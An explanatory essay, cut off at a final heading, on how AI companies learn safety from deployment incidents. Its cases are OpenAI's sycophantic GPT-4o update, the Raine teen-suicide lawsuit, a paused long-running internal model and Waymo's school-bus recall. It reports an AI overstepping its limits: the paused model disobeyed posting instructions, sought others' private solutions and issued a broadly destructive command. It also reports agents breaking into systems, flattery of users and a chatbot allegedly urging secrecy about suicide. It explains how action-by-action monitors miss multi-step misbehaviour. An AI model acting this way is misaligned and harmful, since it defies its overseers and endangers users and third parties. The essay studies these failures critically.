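# Who bears the harm when AI safety is learned from real deployment incidents

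## How AI companies learn safety from systems already in use

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and using lessons from real use to make later versions safer. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has made it a stated principle, and much of the public argument about the practice concerns that company. As with other products, people use AI systems in ways the makers never thought to test. The makers hope to learn, among other things, how their systems hurt people, and they sometimes find out because someone has already been hurt.

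An *incident* is an event in which a system in use, or under test, harmed someone or nearly did. The developer may respond with a *patch*, which is any change made because of the incident, such as retraining, a new filter, a new test or a new product rule. Or it may choose a *rollback*, withdrawing the new version and restoring the earlier one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that flattered users. A rollback works only while the developer still controls the system. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch versions for everyone, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), it cannot recall the copies. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with the most advanced models, explores contingency plans for when risk management before release falls short.

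That earlier risk management is mostly *pre-deployment evaluation*, testing a system before the public can use it. The results can delay a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A *staged release* then gives a small or selected group access to one model and widens that access as evidence comes in, whereas iterative deployment spans a series of models.

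### One failure, from the first user to the next model

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner, and the chatbot wrongly says he can. The steps that follow are typical of real cases.

Before the company can learn from the wrong answer, someone has to notice it. The woman may press a thumbs-down button or write to the company, or she may never find out that the answer was wrong. Automated monitoring may pick up the conversation, a journalist may write about it, or the family may sue. For critical safety incidents, a narrower class than wrong answers in general, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for detection and triage, then investigation and mitigation, then reporting to outside bodies. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the alert may come from automated monitoring, an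 employee or user feedback. All three channels run through the company or its product. The father has no account through which to send feedback, so he depends on his daughter, a reporter or a lawyer to raise the problem.

Next, staff have to decide what kind of failure occurred, because the fix depends on the cause. The model may lack knowledge about one pair of drugs, or it may have a general tendency to reassure worried people. Engineers can write correct answers to questions of this type and fine-tune the model on them, which means training it further on those examples. They can add a filter that catches questions about medicines and refers the user to a pharmacist. They can also turn the failure into a test, such as a few hundred questions about drug interactions that every later model has to pass. The test doesn't fix the fault, but it makes the same fault less likely to go unnoticed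 again.

Companies can also use patches of this kind when making the next model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company built new measures of toxic output, along with classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to detect hate speech, material about self-harm and other content that broke its rules. It then used both to clean the training data for later models.

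Finally, the developer releases the changed model, and the process starts again with its next users. Any bleeding the father suffered would have happened before any of these steps began.

How much developers learn from a failure in deployment depends heavily on how well they diagnose it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, argued in July 2026 that iterative development can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem. He warned that if they patch "the marginal issue over and over", they are sitting on a time bomb. The two approaches can look the same to outsiders for quite a while, because the reported failure stops in both cases.

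Mowshowitz was responding to an actual instance of the loop that took place before any public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the company gave some of its own people limited access to a model for long-running tasks. They saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, worked on the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before it restored limited access. The company took the episode as support for iterative deployment, but it supports trying a system on a small group first at least as strongly.

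### Two ways a failure becomes training data

In the ibuprofen example, someone at the company deliberately picked the failure, decided what the right answer was and put it into the training set, so there is a person who can be asked about those decisions.

Companies also train their models on failures and successes from ordinary use. OpenAI reported in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for making GPT-4 more accurate. It said GPT-4 was 40 percent more likely to produce factual content than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The company also said that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it. A thumbs-up is a less reliable signal than a flag for a wrong answer, which is fairly clear, because it records that the user liked the answer, and the woman with the sick father might well have liked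 being told not to worry.

Users can also influence later models without pressing feedback buttons. They keep the outputs that suit them and post some of these on the web, where developers later collect text to train the next model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) showed that this amounts to a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards those that score well. Engineers normally try to specify the reward themselves.

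The proof is short enough to sketch. In REINFORCE, a standard algorithm of this kind, an output y to a prompt x moves the model's parameters θ in the direction

R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where R is the reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that output, and ∇ log π is the change in θ that would make the output more likely. Now let R be 1 if somebody keeps the output and 0 if not. The discarded outputs drop out of the sum, and what remains is the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning on the kept outputs would move the model anyway. Text from older versions of the model fits in too, with a weight that corrects for how likely the current version is to produce it. So every decision to keep an output works as a reward of 1, whatever the reason for keeping it.

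The same researchers ran the loop on a small open model, Qwen3 4B, with 1,000 tasks in each of three planning puzzles: restacking blocks, scheduling robot rovers, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. A checking program took the place of users and discarded every invalid plan. Each new generation of the model trained on the valid plans from all previous generations, using only the shortest plan when a task had several. After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196 percent for both the blocks and Sokoban, and by 401 percent for the rovers.

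Those are gains in skill, under a checker that never made a mistake. The experiment did not measure any loss of safety. The researchers infer from the proof that when users act as the checker, nobody has written down what they reward, and their preferences may work against the model's safety training or build up a bias from one generation to the next. The inference seems sound about the direction of the effect, but the proof does not establish how strong the effect is in a commercial model, whose developer filters the data and mixes in much else.

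This also limits what the system learns from harm. A discarded output scores zero rather than receiving a penalty. If the woman closes the window and never comes back, the bad answer she received adds nothing to the next model's training through this channel. The failure counts only if someone reports it and someone else selects it.

### OpenAI's case for the practice

The company set out its argument most fully in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from early March 2025. Together with the earlier posts, it comes to this:

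1. AI progress is continuous. Each system is a moderate step beyond the one before, so lessons from one carry over to the next.
2. Nobody can foresee in a laboratory all the ways in which people will use and abuse a system.
3. Society needs time to adapt, and it adapts by meeting systems that improve gradually.

On this view, developers should therefore learn from today's system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

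The claim about laboratories is the oldest of these and has the best evidence. In June 2020 OpenAI opened a private beta that let outside developers build products on GPT-3, a language model, through a programming interface (API) while the model stayed on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI reviewed what customers meant to build and limited how much text they could generate. Its staff had worried most about influence operations (organised political disinformation). In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had found hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. Existing academic tests often did not reflect the risks that showed up in practice. OpenAI had capped the length of outputs to hinder fake articles, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations of its rules. Staff came to suspect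 that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

A company with products to sell has an interest in concluding that it learns from releasing them. Still, the company is admitting that its own forecasts and safeguards failed, which makes its account easier to believe. These admissions show that the tests of 2020 were poor guides, but not that better tests or a longer private beta would have missed the same things.

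The argument from adaptation became prominent in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had made the technology widely known. OpenAI wrote then that society must have time to adjust and that everyone affected should have a significant say in how AI develops. It said that iterative deployment had drawn people into that conversation more effectively than if they had never used the tools themselves, but it offered no measurement of this. The need for society to adapt is the only part of the argument that justifies releasing a system to nearly everyone, since a few hundred volunteers might be enough to address the limits of laboratory testing.

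The premise that AI progress is continuous became explicit in 2025 and has drawn the most criticism. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would meet those conditions. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supported the practice for the models of the time but listed several, from GPT-3 to the reasoning model o1, that had felt like jumps. He expected more jumps, some of them at the point where existing safety methods stop working. OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If that limitation is large, today's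 users are exposed to risk for lessons that may not apply to later models.

None of the three premises specifies how much harm is acceptable in exchange for the learning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to doing so in an interview with Politico in October 2026. He said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, though not the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). In remarks that Wheatley (2026) quoted at more length in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, he added that he would not trade those benefits for a world with no major hacks and no scams, because he expects people to do orders of magnitude more good than bad. His argument compares total good with total harm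 and does not address who bears the harm.

In November, Altman applied the same reasoning to incidents in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into several companies and government systems. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on The New York Times, he described the incidents as lessons in a learning process and said contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

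Other leading developers share part of this outlook. According to the same report, OpenAI and other AI companies have signed a voluntary agreement to assess risks and work with outside evaluators, so they agree, at least formally, on testing before release. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts more emphasis on the pace of development and on law. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Altman backed the call, but told Politico that the two companies still disagree strongly about regulation, and that some people would prefer a single laboratory to control the technology and distribute its benefits. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the rules it proposes would cover only the most advanced models. In public, the companies disagree mainly about how much regulation should constrain those models, and much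 less about whether a developer should learn from a system once people are using it.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's 2025 statement also discussed the company's handling of GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version for fear of malicious use. It gave some news outlets limited access to a demonstration, later released a partial version, and released the full model months after that. Many academic researchers thought the alarm overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. No great harm followed. In the 2025 account, OpenAI attributed its handling of GPT-2 to an older way of thinking, in which AI would arrive in one sudden leap and developers had to practise by treating weak systems with "outsized caution". OpenAI replaced that approach with iterative deployment.

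Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that this got the history wrong. In posts that Nolan quoted, he called the GPT-2 release entirely consistent with iterative deployment and a forerunner of it: "The model was released incrementally, with lessons shared at each step." He wrote that none of the caution had been based on expecting a sudden leap.

Brundage was well placed to know, since he had been closely involved in the discussions about the release and his name comes first on the company's 2022 account of what it had learned from GPT-3. He also had his own decision to defend. But the sequence of events is not in doubt. The model went to a small audience and then to a larger one, which is what staged release means. Mowshowitz read the episode the same way. In his view, staged release is meant to test whether a model is dangerous while its developer can still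 turn it off, and the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight.

Brundage worried about how the company might use the revised history. If its caution over GPT-2 counts as a mistake, then holding a model back looks timid, and anyone who wants to do so needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger; "otherwise, just keep shipping", as he put it. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems. When release is the default, much of the evidence of danger has to come from people the released system has already harmed.

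### The people in the loop

The developer decides when to release a system, which failures to act on and when a patch is good enough, and it earns revenue in the meantime. Early users meet the system before it is fixed, and later users get the fixed version. Someone who keeps the same account for years belongs to both groups, so it is too simple to say that one group bears the harm for another's benefit. The picture is also complicated because many people reach a model through another company's product. OpenAI noted in 2022 that the "user" of its interface may be a business building an application or the person typing into it. That person may not know whose model is answering.

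Non-users are people a system can harm even though they never chose to use it. Examples are the father with the blood thinner, the target of a scam that a chatbot helped write, and the company whose servers an agent breaks into. In its 2022 account, OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in economic terms. It gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which may suit the people who publish it while degrading the information that everyone else relies on.

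The last group, the workers who label harmful material, is easy to overlook because they come in after the incident to help fix the problem. To build a filter for hate speech or descriptions of abuse, a developer needs labelled examples, which somebody has to read and label. In a footnote to the same account, OpenAI called this labelling a critical component of its safety work and the workers' mental health "an industry-wide challenge."

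## How particular incidents led to fixes

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released a faulty version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on a Thursday in April 2025 and began to withdraw it the following Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure at length. New York Times reporters later spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, providing a second account to compare with the company's.

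The fault was sycophancy. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them, and OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, cited a Reddit post by someone who had described an absurd business idea to ChatGPT, which called the idea genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it.

To update ChatGPT, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. They train it partly by reinforcement learning, with several weighted rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In April OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on popularity, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If popularity has weight w, the totals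 are 0.8 + 0.4w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so training favours the flattering answer when w exceeds 0.4. OpenAI believed that the update had weakened the influence of its main reward in roughly this way. It thought other changes, such as those to memory, may have added to the effect, although each had looked beneficial alone.

Before the release, some of the expert testers who try each OpenAI model by hand thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. But it had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published rules discouraged the behaviour and some of its researchers were studying related problems. The company chose to rely on the test results over the testers' impressions, and a week later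 it said that this had been the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a more specific warning. Four employees said that people who tried HH, the internal name for the version that won the A/B test, were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too inclined to prolong conversations and validate people. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but someone who read only the company's account would conclude that nobody had identified the problem in time. A test for sycophancy was also available, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

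The release and its reversal took six days:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began sending the update to users.
- Friday 25 April: It finished the rollout, and Altman announced that the model had improved in intelligence and personality.
- Saturday and Sunday: Staff watched early usage while users complained about the flattery. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to dampen the effect.
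- Monday 28 April: It started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Their exposure to HH lasted less than a week. But GG, the version OpenAI restored, dated only from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which includes GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go further back and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI told the public that they again had a more balanced model, which was true compared with HH. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

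OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement. It also promised sycophancy tests, a trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and notes on the known limitations of each update. These measures protect later users, but OpenAI offered nothing in either post to people who had acted on the flattery in the meantime, nor any way of finding them.

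### ChatGPT and users in crisis

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His death came two weeks before HH was released. If the reporters' dates are right, the version in general use at the time was GG, which OpenAI later restored for all users.

His parents sued OpenAI in August. No court had tested the allegations in Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* when they filed it. They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and told it about suicidal thoughts that autumn. They allege that it gave him information about methods from January and later urged him to keep his intentions from his family. They also allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the chatbot sometimes suggested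 a crisis line while discouraging him from confiding in his family.

The parents also blame changes in OpenAI's rules. Until May 2024, the company's guidelines required the model to refuse requests for content that promoted or depicted self-harm. Under the Model Spec, which replaced them, the model was supposed to let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and not "change or quit the conversation". The parents quote this rule directly, but their claim that OpenAI adopted it to keep people talking is an allegation. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the change, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. According to the parents, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content in February 2025 and asked for extra care instead. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch GPT-4o before a Google event.

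Some of the parents' evidence comes from OpenAI's later tests. GPT-4o had scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions when tested with one request at a time. In August 2025, OpenAI published results from tests with several rounds of conversation, in which GPT-4o scored 73.5 percent. The parents infer that the company had relied on single-request tests before release. The two figures don't prove this, but they show that a laboratory test could expose the weakness if the conversation went on long enough.

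OpenAI had other reasons to look for signs of distress in conversations. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of the harm to users, she told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely people may simply use it more. In March 2025 Altman received a series of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Even then, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for distress.

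On 26 August, the day Adam Raine's parents first filed their suit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The post acknowledged that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date, so it is unclear whether the company knew while Raine was using ChatGPT.

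Changes then came quickly, amid press reports of other deaths, which Axios lists in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. On 2 September, OpenAI announced a 120-day programme in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The company said it would soon send some conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which spend longer on each answer and, in OpenAI's tests, follow safety rules more consistently. Parental controls arrived on 29 September. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if trained reviewers see signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

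The family had asked for more. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), their suit called for mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's parental controls work only if the teenager agrees to link accounts, and the teenager can unlink them later, though the parent gets a notice. The controls therefore do least for teenagers who hide things from their parents, as Adam allegedly did. OpenAI's announcements that autumn did not include an automatic end to conversations, and it kept training the model to calm people and point them to help. It also set out to predict which users were minors, and by May 2026 it was applying extra protections to users it believed were under 18.

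The largest change to the model itself came on 3 October 2025. More than 170 mental-health clinicians had helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. OpenAI published the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It used an automated grader to measure how often the model complied with OpenAI's policies on three sets of difficult conversations, each with more than 1,000 examples. Compliance rose from 27 to 92 percent where users showed signs of psychosis, mania or delusion, from 77 to 91 percent for suicide and self-harm, and from 50 to 97 percent for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

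The "before" scores belong to the GPT-5 version of 15 August. In late August OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental-health emergencies by more than 25 percent compared with GPT-4o. That may well have been accurate, but the tests for delusion and emotional reliance did not exist when the August version launched. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them for the October update from cases that its existing models handled badly, then ran them on the August version. A model will score low on a test made from its known failures, and almost any different model will look better on it. This probably explains some of the rise from 27 to 92, though surely not most of it.

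The clinicians found a smaller improvement. They judged that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, depending on the topic. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

In November OpenAI published scores for the next model, GPT-5.1, along with new figures for the two older versions. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, as OpenAI reported it in each month.

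| Test | August version (October report) | October version (October report) | August version (November report) | October version (November report) | GPT-5.1 Instant (November report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania, delusion | 27.3 | 92.6 | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7 | 97.6 | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 94.3 | 95.0 |

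In the second measurement, the October version still did better than the August version on psychosis and delusion, but no longer on expressed intent to self-harm, where the two were equal. GPT-5.1 then reversed part of the progress. Its failure rate was about twice as high as the October version's on the psychosis test (11.7 percent against 5.6) and about four times as high on emotional reliance.

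The same figures cast some doubt on the September stopgap. GPT-5-thinking, the kind of model OpenAI had said would take over conversations with distressed users, passed more than 95 percent of the self-harm cases but only 46.6 percent of those involving psychosis or delusion, which was still better than the August default.

Measurements from 2026 do not show steady improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports self-harm scores of 83.6, 93.6, 88.4 and 87.8 percent for four successive Instant models, the line that ChatGPT uses by default. OpenAI runs these tests without the filters used in the product, so users should fare better than the scores suggest. It had also introduced harder tests, in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and every reply counts toward the score. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well on those as its predecessor. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in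 *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement on the corresponding measures for the larger GPT-5.5 either.

Long conversations remained a problem. In October 2025 OpenAI had estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in them. In May 2026 it announced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that new updates had improved safe responses by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting point, but since no score can exceed 100 percent, the earlier score was at most about 67 percent, or at most 50 percent if OpenAI meant percentage points. The earlier system had therefore failed at least a third of the time on these deliberately hard tests, many months after the company acknowledged the weakness. OpenAI also added short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and safe responses in self-harm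 cases spread over several conversations rose by 39 percent.

In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long exchange. In the same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal was to raise daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI had chosen HH in April partly because it wanted people to come back each day.

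Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson offered the Raine family the company's "deepest sympathies". OpenAI later asked for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*. The family's lawyers called this harassment. The parents are seeking damages. They also asked for safeguards, and any that OpenAI adopted protect other people's children.

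### A model that OpenAI paused during internal use

The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 was available only to a limited group of users inside the company. It could work on one problem for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user.

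OpenAI described two main failures. In an exercise on training a small language model efficiently, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed the public project's instructions, which ask for results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In another case, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. The existing tests missed such behaviour because OpenAI had designed them for models that worked on shorter tasks. Many safety controls also check one action at a time, so they can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to a result nobody would approve.

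The people exposed were the employees with access and, through the GitHub post, participants in that public project. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but others had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, so if anything the participants gained. If the model had published something confidential, closing the post would not have undone the harm.

OpenAI found that better results on the tests it built from these failures led to safer behaviour in use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions over long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. A new monitor reviewed the whole session and could pause the work and alert the user, who decided whether to continue.

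To test the new safeguards, staff recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI gave no numbers and noted that a rerun does not always produce the same misbehaviour. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command did no damage because it timed out, so the "low severity" label depends partly on luck.

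OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account in July 2026. It had deliberately made the safeguards conservative at first and was adjusting them to interrupt people less. It is unclear how well they have worked since then. By November, Altman was discussing break-ins by OpenAI's agents at other organisations, though these may not have involved this model or these safeguards.

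### Waymo's robotaxis and school buses

Car makers that recall a vehicle in the United States must file a public report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 driverless taxis. Waymo acknowledged that some of its cars had slowed or stopped for a school bus, then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, signals that children may be crossing.

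Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had not caused the problem before. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. As with GPT-4o, the fault came from an interaction between parts and had not appeared in either one alone.

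The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, the date of an incident in Atlanta that the media also reported. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It noted that the cars were covering about two million miles a week and thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, a safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and the company installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The recall followed on 10 December as a formal report of the completed repair. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

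The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, disputed that the repair had worked. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district's lawyer reported 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November to reassure the district about its software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that were still waiting for the fix, but incidents continued after the rollout ended. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* quotes a district spokesperson who counted 20 citations by 1 December. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an Austin case in which a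 car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Waymo tried to learn more by taking two cars to a four-hour test, for which the district supplied seven school buses of different makes. A district official said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed.

In a later incident, on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport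 accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. The fault Waymo described in its recall did not involve remote assistants, so the fix could have worked as intended and still not have prevented this incident.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, a "recall query", into 2,895 Waymo cars, which *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts at close to three-quarters of the company's fleet. The regulator reported that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo finished installing the fix. It will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later cases. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that opening a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total number of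 incidents confidential. Waymo answered that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, a period that includes the spring and the start of a new school year as well as the summer holidays.

The people most exposed were schoolchildren, who were not users of the cars. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law, and the district was still asking in January. Waymo has accepted similar limits for other faults. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that one of its cars drove into a flooded stretch of road on 20 April 2026. The company that same day restricted driving where such floods were likely, before it had a final remedy. In another 2026 recall, over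 closed construction zones, NHTSA noted that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software.

The school-bus recall gave the children and their families nothing directly. Waymo left the reimbursement section blank, and it had nobody to notify because the rule requires notice to owners and Waymo owns every car. Austin issued many $300 tickets, which penalise the company but do not compensate anyone its cars endangered.

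### Which failures could have come to light sooner

The flattery was the easiest problem to catch. OpenAI could have used a sycophancy test of a kind that a competitor already had, or trusted its own testers more, and neither required involving the public. The weakness in long conversations would have taken more work to find, but the later tests found it without putting anyone at risk. OpenAI could not have learned from such tests in 2024 how many people would come to confide in a chatbot. The company wrote in May 2025 that it had not seen as much of this a year earlier. It learned this from deployment, although the study of 981 volunteers had already pointed towards it.

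The robotaxi fault was rarer. Waymo received 12 citations over about seven weeks, or roughly one for every 1.2 million miles at two million miles a week. The true rate of violations was higher because many bring no citation, but a short trial on ordinary streets would probably still have missed the fault. Stopping for school buses is a basic rule of the road, though, and a company that changes how its cars predict other traffic can run simulated encounters with buses before the release. The four hours with seven real buses were probably too few to establish that the cars were safe.

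The failures of the long-running model support OpenAI's argument about laboratories best, since earlier models had given up too soon to reveal them.

### How long the fixes lasted

A developer that rolls back a model already knows how the old version behaves, but that version's faults return too, as happened with GG. Retraining can go further, as the October update did, but later models can lose some of the gain, so the developer has to keep the tests and run them on each new model. OpenAI does this, which is how the decline in GPT-5.1 became visible, but it released the model anyway.

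Whether Waymo fixed the fault depends on how the fault is defined. The company defined it by its cause, a car wrongly registering that it is in a bus's way, and by that definition the repair may have been complete by 17 November. The school district counted every Waymo car that passed a stopped bus, whatever the reason, as a parent would. Restricting where the cars may drive protects children against causes that nobody has diagnosed yet, but makes the service worse for passengers.

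### How far to trust the companies' accounts

OpenAI and Waymo both made damaging admissions about overruled testers, weakening safeguards and a software release that introduced a fault. There is little reason to doubt these admissions, but the companies' assurances deserve less trust. OpenAI presented GG as the balanced alternative although its chief executive had found the recent updates too sycophantic, and Waymo reassured Austin shortly before further violations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, counted two failed fixes and asked how anyone could believe the next announcement that a problem was over.

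How safe a system looks also depends on the measure. Waymo's chief safety officer told Axios that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse than humans at obeying the law around school buses. Both could be right, since one figure is for injuries and the other is for violations, but a company is unlikely to volunteer the second. OpenAI's percentage improvements also give an incomplete picture, because they come without a starting point.

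Austin could contradict Waymo because its buses film the cars that pass them. Employees corrected OpenAI's account of the flattering update by talking to reporters, some of them anonymously because they feared for their jobs. The only account of the paused model comes from the company itself. Outsiders find it even harder to count harm in private conversations, because OpenAI holds the records and a bereaved family can usually see only one person's.

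## Which people have been harmed

### Users in crisis

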